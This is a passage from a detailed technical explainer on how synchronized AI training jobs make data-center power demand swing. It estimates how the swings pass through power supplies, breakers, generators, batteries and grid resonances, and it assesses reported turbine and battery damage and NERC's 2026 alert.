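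In a recording of one model answering requests, power peaks were clear in measurements taken every millisecond, but power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds. This matters for a site because its demand can't change much faster than over 50 milliseconds.

### Why manufacturers allow the peaks

A GPU runs faster when it can draw somewhat more power than its TDP. When Jain and colleagues stopped the MI300X from exceeding its TDP at all, a small Llama model took 26% longer to start its answer. A cap of 1.2 to 1.3 times TDP removed the highest peaks with almost no loss of speed, so a manufacturer could prevent the rare peaks at 1.5 times TDP or more without slowing the GPU much.

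Meta deliberately uses these peaks to speed up training. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes servers with AMD's MI350X GPU, which Meta runs at 1,000 watts. The servers can supply an average of 1.36 times that power for 50 milliseconds, which is more than the industry specification requires. Meta and AMD tuned the GPU's controller to use this extra power. In a synthetic test that alternated matrix multiplication with lighter work, the multiplication ran up to 33% faster than at a constant 1,000 watts. Meta's recommendation models, which choose posts and ads for users, trained 3% to 6% faster.

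The industry specification, the Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, gives example limits for GPU modules. Data center operators and manufacturers agree on common hardware designs through the project. The table compares these limits with Meta's figure, and the last column shows the extra energy each peak would take on a 1,000-watt GPU.

| Peak power | Longest duration | Extra energy |
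|---|---|---|
| 2 × TDP | 20 microseconds | 0.02 J |
| 1.75 × TDP | 2 milliseconds | 1.5 J |
| 1.5 × TDP | 5 milliseconds | 2.5 J |
| 1.25 × TDP | 10 milliseconds | 2.5 J |
| 1.1 × TDP | 20 milliseconds | 2 J |
| 1.36 × power limit, on Meta's MI350X servers | 50 milliseconds | 18 J |

The 25-joule peak in the illustration is larger than any of these. Higher limits cost more because the server needs more capacitors and stronger voltage regulators. Jain and colleagues note that the added cost can extend up the supply chain to the rack and beyond.

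The limits are less clear for NVIDIA's GPUs, which most published training measurements cover. Choukse and colleagues cite the *Power and Thermals* chapter of NVIDIA's GB200 tuning guide for EDP peaks, but the chapter contains no numerical limit. They report that operators can't set the limit on a GB200 below 1.1 times TDP. This is the lowest possible ceiling for the peaks, and the usual one may be higher.

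### What gets past the rack's power supplies

Choukse and colleagues write that designers normally keep EDP peaks from passing beyond the rack's power supply units (PSUs), though this depends on the system. If the peaks do reach the grid, the operator may have to lower the GPUs' power limit.

Whether a peak gets through the PSUs depends more on its energy than on its height. As a rough model, suppose that the PSUs spread every change over 50 milliseconds, about the fastest ramp that Cheerla considers possible for a facility. On a 1,000-watt GPU, a peak of 1.5 times TDP that lasts 5 milliseconds uses an extra 2.5 joules, which spread over 50 milliseconds is 50 watts, or 5% of TDP. A peak of 1.36 times TDP that lasts the full 50 milliseconds would pass through at nearly its full height.

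Slower changes in a rack's power draw reach the grid. When NVIDIA measured a GB200 rack with its older power supplies, the power drawn on the grid side closely followed the fluctuations inside the rack.

Daniel Bizo of Uptime Institute published the best-known estimates for whole racks in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025). He looked at NVIDIA's standard GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, twice as many as Meta's, and has a maximum power specification of 132 kilowatts. He estimates that in the worst case, the rack's power can jump from 60 or 70 kilowatts to more than 150, and that repeated overloads can exceed the specification by as much as 20%.

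An overload of 20% is about 26 kilowatts, or 367 watts for each of the 72 GPUs. If the GPUs caused all of it, they would all be drawing about 1.3 times their 1,200-watt limit at the same moment. Individual AMD GPUs do reach that level, so the estimate is believable as a worst case. Bizo based it on hardware specifications and information from equipment vendors, not measurements, and the published power curve is a simulation of four such racks.

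The risk was lower with the previous generation of servers. Bizo puts the power swing of an eight-GPU server from 2022 to 2024 at up to 4 kilowatts, or 16 kilowatts for a rack of four, and thinks the rack is unlikely to exceed its rating of around 41 kilowatts. That rating includes enough fan power to cool the servers with air at 35°C. Most data centers supply much cooler air, so the fans run slower and leave some power unused. Liquid-cooled racks lack most of that spare power, and their better cooling lets the GPUs overshoot further.

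Bizo thinks a margin of 10% to 15% above the nominal rating is enough for a whole cluster. Storage, network and cooling equipment add steady demand, and the racks' peaks don't coincide exactly.

### Planning for less than the maximum

Every piece of equipment has a nameplate power, the most that its manufacturer says it may draw. Planners usually derate this figure, meaning they reduce it to the power they expect the equipment to use. According to Bizo, derating commonly takes 25% to 50% off the total for a data center's computing equipment, so planners might reserve 50 to 75 megawatts for servers with a combined nameplate power of 100 megawatts.

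Designing a site for much less power than its hardware can draw works only if most programs keep the hardware well below its limit, but a large training job pushes all its GPUs to their limits at once.

Meta's plan for its GB200 racks uses derating, which means reserving less power than the components could draw together, but still allows for every GPU running at its limit. For a rack with 36 GPUs, Ardestani and colleagues counted the GPUs at 100% of a planned limit of 960 watts each, the switches that connect them at 90% of their maximum and the solid-state drives at 60%. With conversion losses, the total came to 56 kilowatts. They then subtracted roughly another tenth, because all the components are unlikely to peak together, and reserved 49.2 kilowatts.

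Without derating, the maximum would have been 72.1 kilowatts, or 1.47 times the reserved power. That is the sum of the components' maximum draws, not a measurement. Some of the component figures are confidential, but undoing the percentage reductions for the others adds only a few kilowatts. The sum therefore probably also counts each GPU at 1,200 watts instead of 960, which would add 8.6 kilowatts. Meta's software limits the GPUs' power, so a rack could approach 72.1 kilowatts for more than a moment only if someone raised those limits or the limits failed.

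Meta also *oversubscribes* the site's power distribution equipment. Main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts supply smaller switchboards, which supply panels rated at 197.5 kilowatts, which supply the racks. The panels' combined rating can exceed that of the switchboard above them, as long as the power allocated to the racks does not.

The average main switchboard had about 160 kilowatts to spare, or 100 watts per GPU, and 13% of main switchboards had less than 50 kilowatts. If the GB200s could overshoot by 36%, as Meta's AMD servers allow, each would draw an extra 346 watts, more than three times the average headroom per GPU.

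NVIDIA now encourages operators to plan with even less spare power. Its MaxLPS software framework moves power between racks as their needs change, which NVIDIA says can fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power. NVIDIA advises operators to size the wiring near the racks for the GPUs' highest power setting and let the software keep the site within its power budget. In tests with GB200 racks, NVIDIA reduced the power reserved for each rack from 125 kilowatts to 90, which makes room for 39% more racks. If all of them drew 125 kilowatts at once, the site would exceed its budget by 39%.

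Those tests used inference, and NVIDIA acknowledges that training leaves less headroom. NVIDIA also relies on the facility's own controls to protect the electrical equipment. An operator who filled a site assuming it would run inference, then used it for one large training job, would depend heavily on the software to keep demand down.

### Testing the claim of 1.5 gigawatts

Baglino's figure is easiest to test by assuming that every GPU on a site overshoots at once. Suppose GPUs use 70% of the racks' power and the racks use 90% of the site's. The GPUs' share of the site is then

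0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

On a 1-gigawatt site, the GPUs would draw 630 megawatts. If every GPU drew 50% more at the same instant and nothing else changed, demand would rise by 315 megawatts to about 1.32 gigawatts, an excess of 32% before the power supplies filter any of it. In Meta's budget for a 150-megawatt site, the racks get 118 megawatts, or 79%. With that share, the GPUs would account for 55% of the site's power and the excess would be 28%.

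Demand would reach 1.5 gigawatts only if all the GPUs drew 1.79 times their TDP at the same moment, adding 500 megawatts. That is higher than any peak Jain and colleagues measured on an AI workload, and the Open Compute Project's example limits allow it for no more than 20 microseconds.

Filtering makes the figure even less likely. In the rough model above, a 5-millisecond peak of 1.5 times TDP adds 5% to a GPU's power at the rack's input and 3% at the site's. A 50-millisecond peak of 1.36 times TDP would add up to 23%. Bizo's margin of 10% to 15% falls between these results and is the most reasonable published estimate for a cluster, though it isn't based on a measurement either.

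However, Baglino may have meant something else by "design capacity". The table lists four possible meanings and the ratio of peak demand to design capacity that each could support.

| Possible meaning of "design capacity" | Peak relative to it | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the GPUs alone | 1.5 for 5 milliseconds, and higher for less | The measurement is at the chips, ahead of any filtering |
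| Power reserved for the racks after derating | Up to 1.47 | Every component in Meta's racks runs at its maximum |
| Budget of a site with 39% more GB200 racks | Up to 1.39 | Every rack draws 125 kilowatts and the software fails to stop it |
| Level expected after energy storage removes the peaks | About 1.43 | The storage is missing or doesn't work |

The last ratio comes from NVIDIA's test of power supplies with built-in energy storage, which reduced peak demand on the grid by 30% while a language model trained. The peak without storage was therefore 1.43 times (1 / 0.7) the peak with it. NVIDIA writes that sites used to need enough capacity for the highest instantaneous demand, and that storage lets operators plan for closer to the average demand. If the storage didn't work, demand at a site planned that way would exceed its design capacity in every training iteration.

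Baglino's phrase "for a split second" fits the first and last meanings best, because an excess caused by derating or oversubscription could last for seconds, until software or a breaker reduced the load. The last meaning would also suit Baglino, whose company develops equipment to manage power fluctuations. But that is a guess, and Malik's article doesn't define the term. The 50% figure is plausible for GPUs, or for a site that depends on storage to remove its peaks, but the published evidence doesn't support it for what a well-planned site draws from the grid relative to its connection's capacity.

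The power readings that operators normally keep can't establish whether demand exceeded the level a site was designed for. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, reports that common tools for reading GPU power sample too slowly and under-report the peaks. Meta's rack sensors average power over a second and log it every few seconds. A 50-millisecond peak at 1.5 times the normal level would raise a one-second average by only 2.5%. Meta's sensors also overstate power, because the PSUs consistently report more than the racks draw, so any excess found by adding up their highest readings would be partly measurement error.

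A decisive test would record voltage and current at the site's grid connection thousands of times per second while one training job used most of the GPUs. The operator would also have to publish the connection's rated capacity in megawatts. Recording both sides of a rack's power supplies at the same time would show how much of each peak the power supplies remove. Meta has connected an oscilloscope to a rack's input to check the accuracy of its sensors, but it gave no figure for short peaks.

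### Why breakers tolerate a brief excess

A 50% overload wouldn't shut a site down if it lasted only a split second, because circuit breakers protect wiring from overheating, and wiring takes time to heat up. A breaker trips sooner when the overload is larger, and takes seconds or minutes to trip when it is moderate. Breakers usually also have an instantaneous trip for short circuits, but it acts only at several times the rated current.

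Ardestani and colleagues give these times for the equipment in Meta's data centers:

| Equipment | Power above rating | Approximate time before it trips |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that supplies racks | 10% | 17 minutes |
| Panel that supplies racks | 40% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 15% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 20% | 45 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 100% | 30 seconds |

A 50-millisecond peak is 600 times shorter than the shortest time in the table. Meta's control software therefore averages each device's power over seven seconds and starts to lower the GPUs' limits when the average reaches about 97% of the device's own limit. Meta's engineers chose to ignore shorter spikes because reacting to them would slow training for no benefit.

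The average heating from repeated peaks is small too. Heat in a wire rises with the square of the current. Take a load that runs at its rated level, jumps to 1.5 times that for 50 milliseconds once every 3.4 seconds, and drops to a fifth of it for 0.4 seconds. Its average heating, relative to a constant load at the rated level, is

(0.05 × 1.5² + 2.95 × 1² + 0.4 × 0.2²) / 3.4 = 0.91

The wire produces about 9% less heat than it would under a constant load, because the dips reduce heating by more than the peaks increase it. A breaker that responds to average heating would therefore not trip.

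Repeated peaks still matter because average heating isn't the only source of wear. Manufacturers give their equipment overload ratings for occasional events, such as the surge when servers start up. A job that peaked every 3.4 seconds would produce about 9 million peaks in a year. Bizo writes that manufacturers don't test components for regularly repeated overloads, which can cause mechanical stress and gradual overheating because parts heat up faster than they cool. The large equipment makers Bizo consulted, including ABB, Schneider Electric and Siemens, generally expect modern equipment to handle the swings if the load stays within its rating. The concern is therefore greatest where planners sized equipment so close to the average load that the peaks exceed its rating.

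The parts nearest the chips are the least protected because they carry the peaks before any power supply has filtered them. Uptime Institute's *AI power fluctuations strain both budgets and hardware* (2025) warns that spikes of only a few milliseconds can, over time, degrade GPUs and the circuit-board components that power them.

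## What the swing does to power supplies, generators and batteries

Electricity reaches a GPU through a chain of equipment: a generator or the grid, a transformer, a backup power system, the rack's power supply unit (PSU) and the voltage regulators beside the chip. A change in the GPU's power draw travels back along this chain. Each piece of equipment can absorb the change only while it has enough stored energy to make up the difference, so very short changes stop near the chip and longer ones reach the generator.

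### How far each change travels

Equipment that can give or take E joules can cover a change of ΔP watts for

t = E / ΔP

Covering a 560-watt change in an H100's power takes 0.56 joules over one millisecond and 224 joules over the 0.4-second dip in the worked example.

The voltage regulators lower the rack's supply, traditionally 48 volts, to the 0.8 to 1.2 volts that processors need. They draw on capacitors, which store energy equal to half their capacitance times the square of the voltage. For illustration, a 1 millifarad capacitor holds 1.15 joules at 48 volts. The electronics stop working if the voltage falls too far. If it can fall by a tenth, only 0.22 joules are usable, enough to supply 560 watts for 0.4 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues likewise write that regulators smooth out processor events shorter than a millisecond.

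The PSU has larger capacitors. To stretch a sudden 560-watt change into a steady 50-millisecond ramp, it has to supply or absorb 14 joules. Capacitors and inductors store little energy for their size, so using them for much more smoothing than this is impractical. Jensen and colleagues consider them suitable only for changes of up to 50 milliseconds.

The batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the servers running during an outage until backup generators start. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to a working group of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, assumes that a UPS battery lasts five minutes. Running a 700-watt GPU for that long takes 210,000 joules, more than 900 times the energy of one dip.

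The UPS has plenty of energy to cover the dips, but it normally doesn't use it that way. Its battery takes over when the grid supply fails, and the rest of the time its converters draw whatever power the servers are using from the grid. Some operators run the UPS in an "eco" mode, which *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes as a direct connection between servers and grid that bypasses the converters. Bizo notes that larger UPS models contain more capacitance and absorb some of the sharpest changes.

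A transformer doesn't smooth out swings in power. It transfers power through a magnetic field that builds and collapses with every cycle of the alternating current, so it can't carry energy over from one second to the next. The changing current also makes the voltage nearby rise and fall slightly, which Choukse and colleagues warn can make lights flicker.

### Why a turbine can't keep up

A generator stores energy in its spinning rotor. When demand drops, the turbine keeps pushing as hard as before, and the surplus energy speeds up the rotor. This raises the frequency of the alternating current.

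Suppose an off-grid site has 100,000 H100s and 100 megawatts of generators, whose rotors store three seconds of full output, or 300 megajoules. The GPUs draw 63 megawatts on average, as in the worked example. If the turbines supply exactly that, each dip to 14 megawatts leaves a surplus of 49 megawatts for 0.4 seconds, or 20 megajoules. This energy speeds up the rotors by about 3%, raising the frequency from 60 hertz to almost 62. The frequency falls back over the next three seconds, before the next dip begins.

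Jensen and colleagues give the permitted frequency range in the United States as 59.9 to 60.1 hertz. Starting from 60 hertz, the rotors in this example could absorb only 1 megajoule, or 10 joules per GPU, before the frequency left that range, which is less than the PSUs absorb.

A large grid has far more spinning mass. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses the standard New England test model, whose generators, including one that represents the whole New York system, together store 78 gigajoules. The same dip would raise the frequency in that model by less than a hundredth of a hertz. This probably explains why most of the reported damage is to generators and batteries at the data centers themselves, while utilities' power plants have so far survived.

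The turbine is much too slow to reduce its output in step with each dip. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, or about 0.1 megawatts in 0.4 seconds, while demand changes by 56 megawatts in the same 0.4 seconds. A controller set to follow the dips anyway may still be cutting the fuel when the GPUs start computing again.

Grid operators limit how fast a customer's demand may change, based on what generators can follow. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta and up to 60 in Denmark. A drop of 56 megawatts in 50 milliseconds is equivalent to about 67,000 megawatts per minute. Choukse and colleagues explain that some utilities exempt small, brief deviations from their ramp limits and compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A steady training job's demand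 can look flat when averaged over such an interval, because the interval covers dozens or hundreds of complete iterations.

| Equipment | Energy it can give or absorb, per H100 | What it does with a change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulators | About 0.2 J (assumed capacitance) | Covers changes shorter than a millisecond |
| PSU | About 14 J | Stretches sudden changes to about 50 milliseconds |
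| UPS | 210,000 J, normally in reserve | Passes on nearly all of it |
| Transformer | Almost none | Passes on all of it |
| Off-grid generator | About 10 J within 0.1 hertz of 60 (assumed inertia) | Speeds up and slows down |

### The frequencies that get through

Engineers often describe a fluctuating load by the frequencies it contains, because equipment responds differently to each one. A power swing that is harmless at one frequency can be harmful at another. Any repeating curve, even an angular one, is a sum of smooth waves. The main wave repeats as often as the curve itself, and the others, called harmonics, repeat two, three or more times as often.

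For a load that jumps between two levels, the height of the main wave is

(2ΔP / π) · sin(πd)

where ΔP is the swing and d is the duty cycle, the share of each iteration spent at high power. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* uses a swing of 667 watts per H100, measured at the grid, and a duty cycle of 0.8. The result is about 249 watts per GPU, or 24.9 megawatts for 100,000. The height counts from the middle of the wave, so from top to bottom the main wave covers about 50 of the 66.7 megawatts.

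For harmonic n, the formula becomes

(2ΔP / nπ) · |sin(nπd)|

The table applies it to the same 100,000 GPUs with a 2.5-second iteration, which matches the 0.40-hertz rhythm that Dominion recorded in Virginia.

| Wave | Frequency | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.4 Hz | 24.9 MW |
| 2nd harmonic | 0.8 Hz | 20.2 MW |
| 3rd harmonic | 1.2 Hz | 13.5 MW |
| 4th harmonic | 1.6 Hz | 6.2 MW |
| 5th harmonic | 2.0 Hz | 0 |

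The harmonics are strong because the dips are short. If demand spent equal time at its high and low levels, the main wave would rise to 42.4 megawatts and the second harmonic would disappear.

These heights are upper limits. Real jobs stay below them, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion*, because waiting GPUs draw more than idle power, iterations vary slightly in length, and smoothing rounds off the jumps. If waiting GPUs draw 140 watts each instead of 100, the main wave shrinks to 23.3 megawatts, and if they draw 350 watts, to about 14.6.

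In the production training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, power fluctuated mostly between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Iterations of a few seconds would produce roughly that range through their main wave and first few harmonics. The power supplies in the rack filter out the chips' fastest power changes but barely reduce these slower swings. As a rough model, suppose that the power supplies average power over 50 milliseconds. A 0.4-hertz wave then keeps more than 99.9% of its height, a 3-hertz wave keeps 96%, and a 10-hertz wave keeps 64%. Anything that repeats every millisecond or faster keeps less than 1%.

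### How resonance enlarges a small swing

If you move your hand back and forth in a full bath, most speeds only make ripples. But if you match the rhythm of the water's own sloshing, each small push adds to the last and the water soon spills over the edge. Power grids also have natural frequencies. When one region's generators run slightly ahead of another's, power flows along the lines between them and pulls them back into step. The generators overshoot, so the power flows back and forth a few times before it settles.

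How much a matching push grows depends on damping, which is how quickly the motion dies out on its own. For a damping ratio ζ, resonance multiplies the response by

Q = 1 / (2ζ)

compared with a much slower push of the same size. With damping of 10% the factor is 5, and with damping of 3% it is 16.7.

In the New England test model, generators in New England and New York oscillate against each other at 0.6 hertz. A training job with 1.67-second iterations swings its power demand at the same frequency. For the 24.9-megawatt wave from 100,000 H100s, the paper's formula gives a power flow between the two regions that swings by 80 megawatts in each direction with 10% damping and by 265 megawatts with 3%. The oscillation builds more slowly with 3% damping but still reaches 95% of its full size in 27 seconds, or about 16 iterations. The paper limits the change in grid frequency to 0.05 hertz, and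 with 3% damping, a job at resonance exceeds that limit if it uses more than 66,900 GPUs.

The swing has to match a natural frequency fairly closely. With 5% damping, the limit is 111,500 GPUs for 1.67-second iterations, but 423,500 for 2-second iterations if only the main wave counts. But harmonics make it easier to hit a natural frequency by accident. A job with 3.33-second iterations has its second harmonic at 0.6 hertz. That harmonic is 81% as high as the main wave, so the limit is only about a quarter higher than for a direct match.

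Power systems have natural frequencies in several ranges. The first three rows of the table cover the large separate grids, or interconnections, that serve most of the United States. The figures for these grids come from NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019).

| What oscillates | Natural frequency | Time per cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Interconnection | 0.16–0.33 Hz | About 3 to 6 seconds | NERC |
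| Western Interconnection | 0.24–0.42 Hz | 2.4 to 4.2 seconds | NERC |
| Texas Interconnection | 0.6–0.75 Hz | 1.3 to 1.7 seconds | NERC |
| Generators in the same plant or in plants close together | 1–2.5 Hz | 0.4 to 1 second | Choukse and colleagues |
| Shafts of turbines and generators | 7 to over 100 Hz | 0.14 seconds or less | Choukse and colleagues |

Training iterations often take about as long as one cycle in the first three rows. The 3.4-second iteration in the worked example would fall in both the Eastern and Western ranges. Dominion's 0.40-hertz rhythm was slightly too fast for the main range of the Eastern Interconnection, which includes Virginia. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz, closer to the range for neighboring generators.

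Power swings may also damage turbine shafts. A large steam turbine has several sections on one long shaft, with the generator at the end. The electrical load brakes the generator, so the shaft twists or untwists slightly when the load changes. If the load swings at certain frequencies, the shaft resonates and the sections rotate back and forth against each other. Choukse and colleagues warn that prolonged resonance can fatigue or break the shaft.

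The main rhythm of training is too slow to cause that directly, and its harmonics are weak at such high frequencies. In the 2.5-second example, the wave at 7.2 hertz has a height of about 2 megawatts. The ripple of 5 to 30 hertz within the compute phase, which Tesla also lists among the reported features of training loads, is a more plausible cause. Its size at a real site is unclear, partly because the sensors utilities use to track oscillations detect slow ones well but miss or distort fast ones (Jenkins, 2026, *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a post for the US Department of Energy). Recording the full electrical waveform would capture both but produce far more data. The case for damage to utilities' shafts therefore rests mainly on theory.

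### The Florida oscillation of January 2019

The best-documented example of a small source making a whole interconnection oscillate is a steam turbine at a gas-fired power plant in Florida. On January 11, 2019, its output started to swing by about 200 megawatts from top to bottom, once every four seconds. A connection to a voltage sensor had failed, so the turbine's controls calculated that the generator was producing much less electricity than the steam should have allowed. To keep the turbine from spinning too fast, they shut the steam valves. Output fell and the apparent mismatch disappeared, so the controls opened the valves again, and the cycle repeated.

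The 0.25-hertz swing was in the middle of the Eastern Interconnection's range of natural oscillation frequencies, and power swung by about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. Control centers across the eastern United States noticed the oscillation but couldn't locate its source, and their shared hotline was out of order. Some generating companies took units off automatic control, and several grid operators were considering shutting down larger units. The oscillation ended after around 18 minutes, when the superintendent at the Florida plant switched the turbine off, still not knowing the cause.

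According to NERC, the event met two of the three conditions for strong resonance. The plant's oscillation matched a natural frequency of the grid, and the plant was in an area that participates strongly in oscillations at that frequency. The third condition, weak damping, was not met because damping was good that day. The same source could have had a larger effect on a day with poor damping.

A generator was the source of the oscillation in this event, but Jensen and colleagues attribute it to a load. They also say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, whereas NERC's findings include no damage to distant generators, only precautions against it. Choukse and colleagues describe the event correctly and add that it caused no serious disruption.

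The comparison with AI is still useful because a grid responds to a change in supply much as it does to an equal change in demand. If the Florida swing was roughly a smooth wave, its height was 100 megawatts, four times that of the main wave from 100,000 H100s. Matching it would take about 400,000 H100s, or about 130,000 Rubin GPUs if their power falls by the same proportion. The largest sites are near or above that size. To cause a similar disturbance, a site's training iterations would also have to be the wrong length, and the swing would have to reach the grid without being reduced by batteries or software. But a training job can keep its rhythm for weeks, much longer than the 18 minutes the faulty turbine ran.

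Other fluctuating loads caused similar trouble for grid engineers decades ago. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* mentions particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters.

### The damage that Bloomberg reported

Malik describes several kinds of damage, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The table lists who reported each one and the mechanism that fits it best. Most of these mechanisms are inferred from the type of damage, since Malik cites no inspection report or failure analysis.

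| Damage | Who reported it | Most likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks in gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person | Fatigue |
| Cracks in turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, CEO of GeoPura | Fatigue |
| Broken cranks on small gas engines | Several of the people interviewed | Fatigue |
| Batteries that needed replacing within months or even weeks | Uptime Institute and others who work with operators | Charge cycling, perhaps with heating |
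| Cooling systems that malfunctioned or wore out early | No specific case | Unclear |

Fatigue is the growth of cracks in metal under repeated stress, even when each stress is far too small to break the part, so the number of repetitions matters a great deal. A generator that starts once a day goes through 365 large changes in load per year, while one powering a training run with 3.4-second iterations goes through about 25,000 a day.

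A turbine can also crack because its hot parts expand and contract with every start and stop, or because of poor maintenance or a manufacturing fault. Ruling out these causes would require examining the broken parts or comparing them with parts from the same model run under a steady load. Cunningham also has a commercial interest, because GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power at some sites.

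The best evidence that the swings put mechanical stress on generators comes from a Tesla test on an AI training load of more than 25 megawatts. Tesla's engineers compared a generator with and without one of the company's Megapack batteries. Without the battery, the generator's output varied strongly and its controls were too slow to compensate. The engineers tracked the movement of the generator's bearings and the vibration of its gearbox as signs of mechanical stress. Tesla sells the battery and doesn't name the site, but it took physical measurements of the link that Malik's sources assert.

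More than a year before Malik's article, Bizo also expected engines to be the worst affected. Bizo described a site whose load jumps from about half of its design capacity to more than 80% within a second, drops back two seconds later and keeps repeating. Bizo wrote that such cycles may be close to the limit of what engine generators can handle and could shorten their lives or make them fail outright, which is consistent with the broken cranks.

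Batteries could plausibly fail early from charging and discharging so often. Suppose that, in the worked example, UPS batteries with five minutes of storage had to keep the site's power demand steady. They would take in about 200 joules per GPU during each dip and release it while the GPUs compute. Each cycle would use 0.1% of their capacity, but 25,000 cycles a day add up to 24 full charges. A battery that lasts 1,000 full charges would reach that limit in six weeks.

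This estimate is pessimistic, since shallow cycles usually wear a battery less than deep ones that move the same total energy. Tesla expects a UPS battery to last about a year if it smooths a training load. It expects its own two-hour batteries to last 20 years, because they hold 24 times as much energy for the same power and so would go through about one full charge a day. Frequent high currents also heat a battery, which ages it faster. Malik doesn't say which kinds of battery failed, so it's hard to tell how much each effect contributed.

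Bizo's warning about repeated overloads of cables and breakers also concerns heating, but none of the specific cases Malik reports is clearly an example. Jennifer Scanlon, CEO of the testing company UL Solutions, told Malik that cracks or wear can lead to arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors and may damage AI chips. Malik mentions no site where this has happened.

An unnamed person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean about 73 days offline per year. Even if the figure is right, it covers every kind of failure. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) says that a site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and that gas turbines at an off-grid site in Virginia were out for 24 hours. The article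 doesn't connect either case to power swings.

### What is known about the Memphis site

The claim about Colossus is the most specific in Malik's article and the least well sourced. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, didn't respond to Malik's request for comment and doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied the cracks since.

The swings are well established. In an August 2024 interview quoted by Tesla, Elon Musk said that synchronized training at xAI's Memphis site was causing power demand to shift by 10 to 20 megawatts several times per second. Swings do the most harm off-grid, and Axios reports that the site ran on mobile gas turbines before xAI connected it to the grid.

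An account of turbine trouble there also predates Malik's article. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, quotes a CNBC video from July in which a speaker says the data center was "blowing out a lot of the natural gas turbines". Owen concludes that the load destroyed them, but "blowing out" could also mean that they only kept shutting down. Owen doesn't name the speaker, who could be Malik's source.

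Malik's source also said that batteries now smooth the swings and reduce the strain on the turbines. There is good evidence for the batteries. In 2025 Tesla listed Colossus, then a site of 200,000 GPUs and about 250 megawatts, as a place where its Megapacks smooth the AI load. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks at xAI's Memphis hub. If each can deliver 2 megawatts, like the model in Tesla's presentation, together they could supply 1.4 gigawatts. That is far more than smoothing alone would need, and Tesla also mentions using them to reduce the site's demand on the grid when the utility asks. The batteries are evidence that xAI took the swings seriously, but not that any turbine cracked.

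### The NERC alert and the Virginia disconnection

NERC's alert of May 4, 2026, is mainly about a different problem from the swings of training, though Malik presents it as a response to the instability that AI data centers cause. The alert was Level 3, which is NERC's highest level, according to Mitchell's *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* counts it as only the third in NERC's 58-year history.

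The full text, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data from data centers and build better models of them.
2. Study how much of this load an area can take, and what happens if a lot of it disappears at once.
3. Review a site again when it grows or changes its use, for example from data storage to AI training.
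4. Test new sites before they enter service, at full load and no load where possible.
5. Make sure that ordinary faults on the grid don't cause data centers to drop off.
6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and data centers.

Some of this would help with training swings. Under the first action, NERC wants grid planners to ask each site for its fastest expected ramp and what it is used for, with AI training and inference listed separately. The recorders could also capture the swings, if they sample fast enough and the utility sets them to record during normal operation. But NERC mentions oscillations only in a footnote, and the alert sets no limit on repeated load swings. NERC also asks for ramps in megawatts per minute, which suits a site starting up better than a site whose load drops by 56 megawatts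 and recovers within half a second.

NERC issued the alert because data centers had unexpectedly disconnected from the grid. According to Utility Dive, a series of these events in the Eastern and Texas interconnections since 2022 led to the alert.

The best-known case of data centers disconnecting together happened in Northern Virginia in July 2024. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, and the voltage dipped with each attempt. According to Tesla, 60 data centers with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts disconnected in response. Their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) protected the servers as intended, but the grid suddenly had 1.5 gigawatts too much power.

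Jensen and colleagues cite this event as an example of the danger of "large, fast swings". It shows what a sudden loss of load can do, and they add that ERCOT considers a simultaneous loss of 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts enough to destabilize the Texas grid. But the disturbance began on the grid, and the data centers disconnected once in response, regardless of what their servers were computing. A training job can itself make power swing every few seconds, even when the grid has no fault.

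## What attempts to remove the swings show about their cause

If power dips because a GPU's arithmetic units run out of work, giving them other work should remove the dips. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have all tried this to protect equipment, and their results also test the explanation. Other remedies change the timing of the work or store energy to cover the dips.

### Filling the gaps with dummy computation

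Microsoft's program, Firefly, shares each GPU with the training job. Choukse and colleagues explain that it checks the GPU's activity about once a millisecond. When activity falls below a set level, Firefly starts multiplying matrices whose results nobody needs, and it backs off when training resumes. Firefly could raise a GPU's power up to its TDP and slowed training by less than 5%.

Firefly is hard to time because power doesn't fall when a transfer starts, but only once the GPU's calculations end. NVIDIA's most reliable power readings come every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to counter a swing that repeats 20 times a second. Faster readings of activity don't distinguish training from dummy work, so Firefly has to pause regularly to check whether training needs the GPU again. Processing these readings also takes up many ordinary processor cores.

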